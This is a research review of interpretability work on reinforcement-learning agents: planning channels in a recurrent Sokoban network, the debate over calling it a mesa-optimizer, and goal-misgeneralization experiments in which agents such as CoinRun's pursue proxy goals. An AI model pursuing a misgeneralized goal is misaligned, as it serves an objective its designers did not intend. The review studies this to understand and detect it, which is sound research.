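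Both routes keep growing over the next ticks, while a winner-takes-all mechanism acts on the box's square. Each direction's short-term channels reinforce themselves and inhibit those for other directions. A small difference in activation therefore grows until one direction suppresses the rest.

As a simplified example, suppose that "down" starts at 0.50 and "right" at 0.40, and that each update reduces each activation by half of the other.

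| Update | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0 |

"Right" is now inactive, and self-reinforcement would let "down" recover. The network's actual updates also include gates and squashing functions, but the effect is similar. By the last tick of the second move, the network has settled on "down" at the box's square. The tie breaks this way because the weights make "down" reinforce itself slightly more strongly than "right" does.

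To test this explanation, the researchers set the kernels connecting the box-down and box-right channels to zero, and both routes stayed active. Long-term channels do not take part in this competition, so the network can keep a plan for later without suppressing it in favour of the next move.

### A route that hits a wall

Taufeeque and colleagues used a 20 × 20 level with a dead end to test whether the network can reject a bad route, because two equally good routes show only how it breaks a tie.

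A route grew backward from the target until it reached a junction, where it could turn or continue straight. It continued straight because the straight-line kernels are stronger. It then hit a wall, turned, and hit a second wall, where a negative activation appeared.

The kernels that extend routes then carried this negative activation back along the route, because they transmit negative numbers as readily as positive ones. A kernel that extends a route forward from a box also carries a negative signal forward from the box's end, and a backward kernel carries one from the target's end towards the box. In the dead-end level, the route had grown backward, so the forward kernels returned the signal towards the junction. The signal weakened the straight option there, and by the tenth move the network had found a route that worked.

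To check that the negative activation caused the change, the researchers made the activation positive at the second wall. The network did not backtrack, and its plan went through the wall. The experiment used only this level, so it doesn't show how often the network backtracks in this way.

### Tests across many levels

Individual levels can be misleading, so Taufeeque and colleagues also tested whether the path channels hold the information the network needs from one move to the next. At each step, they ran the network on the previous observation with an empty memory, then replaced one group of channels' activations with those from this run. This erased anything the group had carried over from earlier steps but kept its response to that observation.

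| Channels reset | Fall in solve rate on medium levels |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The other 37 channels | 10.5% |
| 37 randomly chosen path channels | 41.3% |

Resetting 37 path channels did about four times as much damage as resetting the 37 other channels, so the difference doesn't come only from the number of channels. Resetting the other channels had a small effect even though some of them are essential. The network can't move without the next-action channels, for example, but it recalculates them at every step and so depends little on their old contents.

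In their second test, they changed activations according to the labels and recorded whether this altered the agent's move as intended. The test used 10,000 steps from Boxoban levels, and its results can be compared with those of the probes from the 2024 paper.

| What the researchers changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, board-wide | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, local | 98.9% |
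| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Activations along the box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Activations along the agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

The result for the box-movement probe is much higher than the 49% in the previous section because Taufeeque and colleagues scored it in two ways. The 49% is an average over attempted changes of direction. For the higher figure, they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, since the agent often did not follow an edit that would push a box into an obvious dead end.

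For box movements, channels labelled by hand did about as well as a fitted probe, or slightly better, with overlapping margins of error. Hand labelling had a larger advantage for the agent's own movements, but those channels still scored only 53.2%. This is partly because they affect the next action only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included steps when it was.

The researchers also improved the network by changing its weights. On boards much larger than those in training, activations faded as a route grew, and the network failed to connect distant boxes and targets. Strengthening the kernels that maintain the memory by 20% let the network solve the dead-end level at sizes up to 40 × 40, while the original failed at 30 × 30. It also raised the largest zigzag level the network could solve from 15 × 15 to 25 × 25. When the kernels were strengthened by 40%, the route on the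 40 × 40 dead-end level got stuck in a loop and could not backtrack.

Four more networks with the same architecture, trained from different random starting weights, developed a similar organisation. An automated method found 28 to 36 channels for movement and next actions in each network, including short-term and long-term ones. The method can't fully replace inspection, since its F1 score for finding box and agent channels was 73.7%. All four networks had kernels that extend routes in both directions, and most showed clear inhibition between competing directions.

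In the original network, the competition appeared in the first 1% of training. Between about 10 million and 19 million steps, the connections between directions changed from mutual support to mutual inhibition. They later grew stronger but kept the same pattern.

### Do the activations resemble Q-values?

The box-movement channels are similar in form to Q-values. If we treat a box's square as the state and a push as the action, the channels provide a number for pushing the box in each direction from that square, even if the box has not reached it yet.

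The activations also change in a way that resembles a value calculation. In the Bellman equation, a bad outcome lowers the value of the moves that lead to it. Similarly, the negative activation from the wall lowered the activations along the route leading to it. Competition between directions then favours the one with the highest activation, much as a Q-learning agent picks the action with the highest Q-value.

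The wall experiment is the best evidence for this interpretation. The researchers changed the sign of an activation at the end of a route, rather than directly inserting a new move at the junction, and the network kept the route it would otherwise have rejected. One would expect this if the activation helped evaluate the route.

Value in the Bellman equation passes only from later states to earlier ones, but path-channel activation moves both ways. An obstacle near a box can therefore reduce activation near the target, even though the return from a square near the target does not depend on how the box got there. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a plan's effective value as an equilibrium of these influences that no single activation stores.

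The competition removes information that a Q-function would keep. In the level with two equally good routes, "down" and "right" should have equal Q-values throughout. Their activations start out similar, but by the end "down" is active and "right" is suppressed, so a researcher who looked only at the final activations might conclude that going right was worthless. If any activations in this level resemble Q-values, they are the early ones, before the competition has finished.

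The network also treats each box separately, while the return depends on the whole board. On an empty 8 × 8 playing area, four identical boxes and an agent can be arranged in about 38 million ways, and a full Q-function has four values for each arrangement. The box-movement channels represent pushes from individual squares on the current board. A push that brings one box closer to its target may block another box, and the path channels have to resolve such conflicts without looking up the value of the whole arrangement. Each of the three layers also has its own activations and its own version of the plan, and these may differ between layers.

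The size of an activation is also not a reliable measure of return, because it depends partly on the strength of the kernels, as the tie between "down" and "right" shows. On a 40 × 40 board, activation fades with distance because the kernels are too weak to maintain it. Strengthening them restores the activation without any change in the reward. Taufeeque and colleagues report that path-channel activations do not capture the cost of each step.

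An actor only needs to rank actions, so a weaker interpretation also fits much of the evidence. The path channels might encode a policy for positions a box could reach, such as "if a box arrives here, push it right." Negative activation would then revise this policy instead of lowering an estimate of return. The interventions can't easily distinguish the two interpretations, because increasing the activation for "right" both adds a rightward push to the plan and raises that push's supposed value. Resetting the path channels likewise erases both the plan and the supposed values.

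A more direct test could record activations before the competition, force the agent along each route, and measure the returns. If the activations are value estimates, they should predict which route has the higher return, even when both routes work. In Sokoban, though, workable routes differ little in return. Every solved level gives the same 14 points before step penalties, because the rewards and penalties for moving boxes on and off targets cancel out. An activation that only distinguished workable routes from blocked ones would therefore capture most of the variation in return.

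The path channels qualify as a value function if the term covers any internal score that collects evidence about a route and helps select it. The evidence does not show that they meet the stricter definition, which requires estimating expected return for the whole state. The critic's output is a separate estimate, which the network probably calculates by counting active squares in the path channels.

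### How the claim changed

Taufeeque and colleagues name both a transition model and a value function in the subtitle of the 2025 version. In the abstract, they compare the activations to a value function and state that the activations' magnitudes determine when the network backtracks and which branch survives. They also present the network as an existing example of a mesa-optimizer, with an internal planning process and a learned value function.

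The published version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, drops the value function from its title and doesn't mention one in its abstract. The abstract describes the kernels as "part of a learned transition model" and calls the algorithm "planning-like". The paper still compares path-channel activations with a Q-function, but no longer presents the comparison as a main result.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues repeat the claim in a softer form in the slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. They list plans, a transition model and "sort of a value function" among the things they can identify, and still call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer.

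The 2024 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network did not search by comparing the values of several plans, but the later work found competing routes present at the same time and a mechanism that selects between them. Whether this amounts to such a search depends largely on whether activation strength counts as an evaluation of outcomes.

The network's objective is harder to locate than the term "mesa-optimizer" might suggest. No one has shown that any single activation represents "put the boxes on the targets". The objective seems to lie partly in where the kernels start and stop routes and in which obstacles produce negative activation. Changing the goal would probably require changing several of these mechanisms.

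### What remains unexplained

Even this network has not been fully reverse-engineered, as Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of its 96 channels. They are confident that these channels affect the action only through the short-term path channels, and suspect that some contain heuristics for difficult levels. Such heuristics could influence which route the network chooses, so they matter for any claim about what the activations evaluate.

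According to the researchers' notes on individual channels, the activation at a single square in one third-layer channel stays at a constant negative level for the first half of an episode and then rises steadily. The researchers suggest, with a question mark, that it might track value or the number of steps. The rise is consistent with both, since an agent that is solving a level gets closer to the final reward with each step. Comparing successful episodes with ones in which the agent is stuck would help tell them apart.

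Averages over many kernels show the patterns expected for extending a route, but most of the individual box-down kernels that the researchers displayed do not match the ideal pattern. Several kernels may combine to extend a route, or some may have other functions as well.

The known mechanisms don't fully explain the agent's choices. For example, it sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, then returns to the first to shorten its walk, and it's unclear what determines when it switches. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can also change which plan the agent chooses in ways that don't match the best solution.

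The four additional networks make it less likely that path channels are an accident of one training run, but all the networks share an architecture and play the same game. Sokoban's grid fits a ConvLSTM's memory unusually well because each square has its own set of activations. An ordinary LSTM's memory isn't arranged as a grid, so a researcher could not find a route by looking for a line of active squares. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban and in a DRC agent that plays Mini PacMan, a small maze game with food and ghosts, but this evidence does not show that either network evaluates its plans with activations like these.

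## The missing step cost in the Sokoban network

Training penalized the Sokoban network by 0.1 for every step, so an accurate value estimate should be lower for a longer route. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the path channels, whose activations mark where a box will go next, do not capture plan length at all. In the 2025 version of their paper, they call this a benign difference between the network's value function and the training reward. This difference is probably the clearest distortion researchers have found in a recurrent agent.

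The step penalty and discounting both favored shorter routes during training, so activations that ignore route length leave out both effects. Suppose a level has a single box, each square of its route takes one step, and the last push earns 11 (1 for reaching the target and 10 for solving the level). With the training discount factor of 0.97, a 7-square route is worth about 8.5 at the start and a 13-square route about 6.5. Without the step penalty, they would be worth about 9.2 and 7.6, so discounting accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap.

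### Two routes written into memory

In most levels, the network finishes building the shorter route first, so its choices don't show whether it selects a route for its length or for being finished first. Taufeeque and colleagues separated these factors in a level where a box could reach its target by a 13-square route on the left or a 7-square route on the right. They wrote most of each route into the starting hidden state and varied how many squares were missing.

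| Squares missing from the 13-square route | Squares missing from the 7-square route | Route the network chose |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 13 squares |
| 3 | 2 | 7 squares |

An agent that compared lengths would take the 7-square route both times. In the first run, both routes reached the target, but the longer one arrived with a higher activation, and the winner-takes-all mechanism removed the shorter one. In the second run, the shorter route was closer to completion and won. The researchers conclude that the network favours the plan closest to reaching the target over the plan with the fewest squares.

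Both routes had the same gap, so closeness to the target can't explain the first result by itself. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the longer route's strength to the kernels that extend routes in a straight line, which have larger weights than the kernels that turn. The shape of the last few squares may therefore have decided the outcome. A bias between directions could also have contributed. One broke the tie between "down" and "right" in the level with two equally good routes, and "left" may have a similar advantage over "right". Reflecting the level to put the long route on the right would test for this bias, and adding a bend just before the target would test the explanation based on kernel weights.

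Ties can also make the agent waste steps. In a level from the 2024 paper, the agent had two equally good paths. Taufeeque and colleagues saw it walk three steps to the right, return to where it started and then go left. The detour took six steps, which reduced its reward by 0.6.

### Why short routes usually win

The network extends a route from both ends at once. If each end grew by one square per update, a 7-square route would join up after four updates and a 13-square route after seven. That would give the winner-takes-all mechanism three updates to suppress the longer route before it joined up. Real routes grow less regularly. In a 20 × 20 level, they extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four moves.

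Breadth-first search, a textbook method for finding paths, has the same property. It explores every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. The first route it finds is one of the shortest, although it never compares route lengths.

This seems to work well on ordinary levels. On new levels of the kind it trained on, the network solved 99.3% and had an average return of 10.52. A solved level earns 14 points minus 0.1 per step, so the average solution must have taken about 33 steps. The median solution length for the training levels is 30. An average and a median aren't strictly comparable, but these figures don't suggest that the network often takes long detours.

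Small differences in step cost also affected the policy the network learned. Taufeeque and colleagues trained new versions that could wait in place, with a penalty of 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1 per wait, while the penalty per move stayed at 0.1. When the penalty for waiting was lower, the new networks waited more and walked in circles to gain time less often, and the total number of steps they spent on the two stayed roughly constant. These results don't show that a trained network calculates the cost of a step when it chooses between routes.

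Selection by speed should fail when a shorter route becomes available after the network's memory already holds most of a longer one. A researcher could test this without editing the memory by letting the network plan a long route and then removing a wall to open a shortcut. A network that compares lengths should switch to the shortcut, while one that takes the first workable route might not. Since walls never disappear in training, the test would be stronger if the researcher also checked that the network detects the change.

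Results from Taufeeque and colleagues in 2024 suggest that the network can drop a longer route. In a nearly empty level, they used a probe to steer a box along an indirect path for four moves. When they stopped, the network found a shorter path and followed it. They report that the network usually replaces a poor plan once they stop imposing it. However, their edits changed the memory only at the current square of the box, target or agent. The rest of the memory may still have contained the better plan, in which case the network didn't need to compare lengths to return to it.

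### A critic that may count squares

The critic's output does reflect length, since it could not otherwise predict return so well. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network computes this output by counting the active squares in the path channels. The layer that feeds the critic receives the activations of every square, so it can easily compute a weighted sum of them. In the single-box example, six extra squares lower the value by about 2, so the critic would need to subtract roughly 0.33 per active square.

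If this is right, the network contains two valuations. The path channels select a route without regard to its length, and the critic estimates the return from whatever those channels contain. Because the actor doesn't take the critic's output as input, the critic's estimate, which includes the step cost, would not affect the choice of route. A probe fitted to the critic's output would still detect the step cost in the hidden state.

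The level with two routes could test this. When the network settles on the 13-square route, the critic's output should be about 2 lower than when it settles on the 7-square route, but the winning route's activation at the box's square should be no weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues do not report the critic's output in that experiment.

Other tests could distinguish counting from a real estimate of return:

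- At the start of the experiment, the memory contains 11 squares of one route and 5 of the other. A critic that simply counts would include all 16, so its output should rise when the losing route disappears. An accurate estimate of return would not be lower just because the box has a second way to reach the target.
- When the network gets thinking steps before its first move, its plan grows although the position stays the same. A counting critic's output should fall as the plan fills in.
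- If a researcher activates a few path-channel squares far from any box, the critic's output should fall even if the agent's next moves don't change.

The critic must not only count squares but also detect boxes that have no route to a target, such as a box stuck in a corner. If it only counted squares, it would give a high value to a position that can't be solved. Tracing the weights from the path channels to the critic's output would show whether it combines the count with this detection.

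### Greed over the first boxes

The network also departs from the best policy by placing its first boxes too soon. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at levels that the network failed when it started immediately but solved after six thinking steps. Without the thinking steps, it pushed the first box in these levels onto a target about four steps too early.

In one level, the agent without thinking steps first pushes box C one square to the right. When it then tries to bring box A to its target, it blocks the way for box B, and the level becomes unsolvable. After six thinking steps, the agent places A first, which leaves room for B, and solves the level.

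The network probably acts greedily because it often moves before its plan is complete. With the same weights, more computation made it less greedy. From its behaviour alone, one might infer that it overvalues the reward of 1 for placing a box compared with the 10 for solving the level. But a network with that objective should stay greedy after thinking, because extra time would only help it find greedy plans more reliably.

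Acting early may be sensible under the training reward. In the earlier example, solving a level was worth about 19 points more than getting stuck. Six thinking steps raised the solve rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points, which is worth about 0.9 points per level. If the step penalty applied to those steps, it would subtract 0.6 points. The agent already solves 99.3% of levels of the kind used in training, so solving every one would add only about 0.13 points per level. Discounting makes waiting even less attractive because it reduces the value of later rewards.

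Most of the benefit of thinking time appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, and it grew slightly until about 200 million. After that, it stayed steady on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network got better at detecting when a medium level needs more thought, and so became less short-sighted by default.

More thinking steps don't always help. The success rate on medium levels dips slightly beyond 16 steps. In one level from another collection, the network succeeds with 0 to 16 thinking steps and fails with 32 or more. In another case, thinking led it to solve a level with a less efficient sequence of pushes. An agent that kept improving its plan by a fixed measure of value probably wouldn't get worse with more thinking, so the extra computation seems useful but unreliable.

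### Plans that fade on large boards

The network was trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and it fails on much larger ones in a way that could look like the effect of a strong penalty on long routes. Taufeeque and colleagues tested it on zigzag levels, where the agent must move boxes from the left side through vertical lanes to targets on the right. These levels are simple but long. The network failed on levels of 16 × 16 and larger, however many thinking steps it received.

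The agent receives a penalty for every step whether or not it solves the level, so solving it late is still better than never solving it. A preference for short routes therefore would not explain these failures. The fading activations described in the previous section suggest a simpler cause, because they keep a plan from extending beyond about 10 to 15 squares on a 40 × 40 board.

This fading resembles discounting because more distant squares get smaller numbers. But when the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2, the same network could complete tasks it had failed, so the failures probably reflected limited capability rather than a different goal.

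On still larger boards, the repair fails because the activation fades again despite the stronger weights. A larger factor can help, but it makes the network brittle. When a factor of 1.4 trapped the plan in a loop on the dead-end level, activations on other squares changed rapidly and at random. Multiplying all the network's weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, worked less well than the original change.

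Another failure, harder to interpret from behaviour, occurs in a level where the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target. This can be explained by internal evidence that the network plans for each box separately and has to resolve conflicts between those plans afterwards. Without that evidence, an observer might conclude that the agent has a peculiar goal concerning that target.

Thinking time corrects many of the greedy openings, and stronger weights restore many of the faded plans. But nobody has reported a similar fix for the missing step cost, one that makes the network choose the 7-square route when both routes lack two squares. The obvious first test is to give the network thinking steps in that level and see whether it ever goes back to the shorter route. If it doesn't, limited time is a less likely explanation for the choice.

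### The dispute over the mesa-optimizer claim

In the 2025 version, Taufeeque and colleagues state that their work establishes that an agentic mesa-optimizer exists. Other researchers had argued that transformers, the networks behind most language models, are mesa-optimizers because they perform linear regression on examples in their input. Taufeeque and colleagues consider this hardly agentic and contrast it with the Sokoban network, which acts over many steps in an environment that its actions change.

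Taufeeque and colleagues' slides for the 2026 conference define search, or optimization, as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. They have identified much of this process in the network, which represents competing routes, extends them according to the rules of the game, and suppresses all but one.

They also have evidence from many levels that negative activation removes plans. They collected cases from 512 levels in which a plan's activation fell by more than half in one step, after a neighbouring square had become negative. When they made the negative square positive, the plan kept its strength in 85% of cases for long-term channels and 49% for short-term ones. They expected a lower figure for short-term channels, where negative activations also help to choose between directions and avoid getting boxes stuck. These results give much broader support for backtracking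 than the dead-end level does.

The weaker part of the claim is the criterion for the best plan. In an appendix, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish a heuristic, which determines what a search algorithm explores next, from a value function, which determines which plan it chooses at the end. The two are hard to separate in this network because the route that grows fastest usually suppresses the others before they are complete. One could describe the network either as having a value function that ignores how long a route takes, or as a search procedure that returns the first workable route and never evaluates complete routes.

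The second description changes what the missing step cost implies about goals. A programmer who wanted the fewest possible steps could reasonably use breadth-first search, and nobody would conclude from the lack of a length comparison in the code that the programmer didn't care about length. Taufeeque and colleagues write that the kernels encode the network's preference for shorter paths. On this view, the preference lies in how routes grow rather than in the numbers attached to them.

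The objection has a limit. Breadth-first search can't return the longer of two routes if it starts from scratch, but the network carries its memory from step to step, so it can start with one route further along than another. If it then picks the longer route during normal play, its procedure doesn't reliably minimise steps, and the preference still differs from the training reward even if we call it part of the search.

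An earlier project from the same line of research raises a different doubt about the label. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network that marks dead ends in a maze until only the path between two points remains. The author calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but considers it of little use for studying more capable mesa-optimizers because its range of goals is so narrow. Those mazes have no loops, so only one route connects any two points and the network never has to compare path lengths. The Sokoban network has a harder task, with several boxes and irreversible mistakes, but its goals are also narrow. It can adapt to new positions of boxes and targets, but no one has shown that a researcher could give its planning process a different kind of objective.

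Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer depends on how strict the definition is. The network is a good example under a broad definition that requires only an internal process that generates plans and selects among them. Hubinger and colleagues require an objective represented inside the system, and the case for meeting their definition is incomplete because the objective seems to be spread over many kernels and nobody has isolated it.

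There is less evidence for the distortion than for planning. The two-route experiment used one constructed level and a hidden state that the researchers set by hand. In normal play, a nearly complete route might come with other activity, such as a plan for the agent to reach the box, and the lack of that activity in the experiment could affect which route the network chooses. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected a related problem in 2024, when they thought their edits might have made the network malfunction by leaving contradictory information on other squares.

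A larger study could avoid hand-written states by recording many moments in ordinary play when a box has two competing routes. One could then fit

log-odds(route 1 wins) = β₀ + β₁ΔL + β₂ΔG + β₃ΔT

where ΔL is the difference in length between the two routes, ΔG the difference in the number of squares still missing, and ΔT the difference in the number of turns. If route 1 is always the one that starts in a particular direction, β₀ measures the bias towards that direction. The researchers' account predicts that β₂ is clearly negative and that β₁ is close to zero. A clearly negative β₁ would mean that length matters even between routes that are equally close to completion. The study would need enough cases in which the longer route is nearer completion, since length and the number of missing squares would otherwise be too closely correlated to separate.

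"Benign" is a fair description of the consequences in Sokoban, where the network solves nearly all ordinary levels in a reasonable number of steps. The consequences are mild because shorter routes usually connect first and the step penalty is small compared with the reward for solving the level. If the penalty had been 1 per step instead of 0.1, taking the 13-square route instead of the 7-square one would have lost 6 points before discounting, more than half the reward for the last push. Training with that penalty might also have produced a different network, so the result doesn't show that a recurrent agent would ignore a larger one.

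## Actors and critics that learn different goals

To find out which goal an agent learned, a researcher can test it in a new environment that separates things that always appeared together in training, such as the doors and the colour red in the earlier mazes. The researcher then records where the agent goes and what its value estimate responds to. If the agent goes to one thing and its value estimate responds to another, the value estimate is a poor guide to behaviour.

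The main experiments of this kind used feedforward agents, which have no memory and choose each action from the current observation alone. The value estimate was the critic's output and was not decoded from a hidden state. These experiments can show that an actor and critic trained together generalise differently, but not what a recurrent agent's memory would contain.

### A wrong goal or a lost skill

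Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that earns little reward in a changed environment may be using its skills to pursue a different goal, or it may have stopped working. To tell these apart, the researchers ask whether the agent's path looks more like that of a goal-seeker or a "device", which follows a fixed rule from observations to actions.

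p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · prior(d)

Here τ is the path, R is a possible reward function, and d is a possible device. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and p_agent is larger than p_device on average. Multiplying p(τ | R) by the prior for R also shows which goals best explain the path.

Langosco and colleagues tested this definition on scripted paths through a 20 × 20 grid. Their goal-seeker heads for a particular square but sometimes moves at random, and their device reacts only to the type of square in front of it. Smaller numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation.

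| Scripted behaviour | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of a goal-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation quickly takes too much compute as environments get larger, and it is hard to choose a sensible prior over goals, so Langosco and colleagues instead proposed a plausible goal for each agent in their video-game experiments. The definition concerns only behaviour, so a network can count as a goal-seeker without representing a goal. The researchers explicitly don't claim to have found a mesa-optimizer.

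### A coin in the wrong place

In CoinRun, a platform game from the Procgen suite, the player starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged obstacles skilfully, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

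An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so the researchers also measured how often their agent would have touched an invisible coin. The trained agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than it would have missed an invisible one, which suggests that the coin influenced it slightly.

The case that the trained agents have a goal depends on how competently they reach the end of unfamiliar levels. Running past the coin is not enough, because the baseline agent in *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, also does this while choosing at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right.

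Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, but other tasks may need a larger share. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a small share can be too little. If returns range from 0 to 1 and the two goals conflict in 1% of levels, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return may therefore leave the agent with the wrong goal.

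Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with feedforward agents controlling a mouse in grid mazes. When the cheese was usually in a corner, agents trained in the standard way kept going to the corner until about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese was usually on a dish, separating the two in 1% of levels was enough. They also tried methods that favour levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. These methods usually found the rare levels where the goals conflict and trained the agent on them more often. The strongest version, which calculated each level's best return exactly, avoided the wrong goal even when only 0.001% of the original levels separated the two goals.

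### More keys than chests

The goals in Keys and Chests conflict even though no object changes place. The agent explores a maze, picks up keys and uses one to open each chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where almost every key is worth collecting, and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

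In the test mazes, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Collecting the useless keys delayed the reward, which lowered the agent's discounted return. Sometimes the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because it encountered them more often than rewards, which made collecting them an easier goal to learn.

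In an accurate value function, a key would raise the expected return only if the agent needed it to open a chest. Once the agent held enough keys for every chest, another key would add nothing. Langosco and colleagues did not test the critic in this game. Adding surplus keys to the agent's inventory and recording the critic's output would show whether the critic has made the same mistake as the actor.

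### The actor and critic, tested separately

Langosco and colleagues tested the actor and critic separately in CoinRun. They trained the agent with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common actor-critic method. The actor and critic shared a convolutional network that processed the image, and each had its own layers on top.

They first compared the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

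In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so a high value there is correct. Removing the coin from the end should lower the value, but it doesn't. An agent that keeps running right will collect almost nothing after passing the coin, so an accurate estimate would drop nearly to zero.

To see which parts of the image mattered to the critic, the researchers calculated how much its output would change if each pixel changed slightly. In the resulting maps, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They treat the maps cautiously, since enemies and saw blades sometimes stood out too, and the maps don't rule out some influence from the coin.

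An agent that runs past the coin could be trying to reach the end wall or to move right. The researchers made the wall permeable to distinguish between these two goals.

| Possible goal | Coin moved to the middle | End wall made permeable |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the coin | Goes to the coin | Still goes to the coin |
| Reach the end wall | Runs past the coin to the wall | Stays at the wall or returns to it |
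| Move right | Runs past the coin to the wall | Keeps going beyond the wall |

The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times. Each time, it went through and kept moving right. In a typical episode, the critic's output peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall and fell after the agent passed through. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor learned to move right while the critic learned to assign high value to the wall.

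After passing through the wall, the agent doesn't go back, even though going back would return it to the states with the highest estimated value. This is the most informative part of its behaviour, because the crossing itself might be an accident. The wall was solid in training, so the agent could have learned to stay beside it by pressing right, which would now carry it through.

The agent never saw the area beyond the wall in training, so the critic's output may be low there because the image is unfamiliar, rather than because the critic assigns a higher value to the wall. The comparison of images with and without the coin is less affected by this problem, because its images come from ordinary parts of levels. It shows that the coin doesn't affect the critic's output, but not that the critic would give a wall a higher value than open ground.

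### How they can come apart

An actor can learn a different goal from the critic that trained it because the critic influences the actor only through the situations that occur in training. In those situations, moving right led to both the wall and the coin. The episode ended at the coin, so the actor never learned what to do afterwards.

Suppose the critic's output is 8 beside the wall and 3 beyond it. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, the prediction error for crossing is

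δ = 0 + 0.999 × 3 − 8 ≈ −5.0

The test uses fixed weights, so the critic no longer affects the actor. If training continued in these levels, the critic's error would make the actor less likely to cross.

The two parts also need different information. To act well in training, the actor only needs to keep moving right and avoid obstacles. The critic has to estimate how likely the agent is to reach the coin and how soon, so a landmark at the end of the level helps. Garcin and colleagues found a similar difference in agents whose actor and critic had separate networks. Compared with a shared network's features, the critic's contained 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the actor's contained 20% less. Relative to the same baseline, successive features in the actor contained 23% more information about the action taken between them, and those in the critic contained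 48% less.

This could explain why a critic would rely on a wall and an actor on a direction, but nobody has tested it in CoinRun. The actor and critic in Langosco and colleagues' agent also shared most of their network, so any specialisation must have been in how the upper layers used the shared features. Sharing a network evidently doesn't guarantee that an actor and critic generalise alike.

### What the critic alone would suggest

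A researcher who had only the critic might use the rearranged Bellman equation to infer the agent's goal. In the example above, the value drops from 8 to 3 when the agent crosses the wall, which implies a reward of 8 − 0.999 × 3, or about 5, for that step. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the agent's goal is to reach the wall, and wrongly predict that it stops there.

Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true value function, so improving the critic would not necessarily help. The critic's output would fall when the coin disappeared, which would look reassuring, but the actor would still run past every coin. CoinRun is an example of one of the four combinations of value and behaviour described earlier, in which the value neither matches the training reward nor guides the agent.

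The experiment doesn't show whether the actor uses some other estimate of value. Its layers might compute an internal score that rises as the agent moves right, or they might contain only a rule for moving right. Langosco and colleagues didn't probe the actor's activations or intervene on them, and their behavioural results fit both possibilities.

An actor may also lack a single goal that holds in every situation. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network that Langosco and colleagues trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network goes to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others. Comparing the actor's goal with the critic's would therefore require many mazes, since the two might agree in some and not in others.

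Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to summarise such choices. They trained 108 convolutional agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour, some of them with a second goal in a later stage. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, testing all 276 pairs 100 times. They gave each object a score s, so that

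P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences, although they had never been offered a choice between goals during training.

This formula is the softmax rule for two options, where each score corresponds to a value divided by the temperature. If the actor's choices followed the critic, the critic's output should be higher in mazes with higher-scoring objects, after averaging over layouts and distances. Brown and Young studied only behaviour, so this comparison remains to be made.

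### Editing the world of a critic

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* applies a finer version of the same method to Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft. The agent, again trained with PPO, can unlock 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe. It receives a reward of 1 for each achievement, but only the first time it unlocks it in an episode. It also receives +0.1 for each point of health it gains and −0.1 for each point it loses.

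*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* states that the agent has no memory. The critic's output still falls from a high value to nearly zero over an episode, as it should when few rewards are left. In the study, the critic turned out to use the inventory to tell how far the agent had got.

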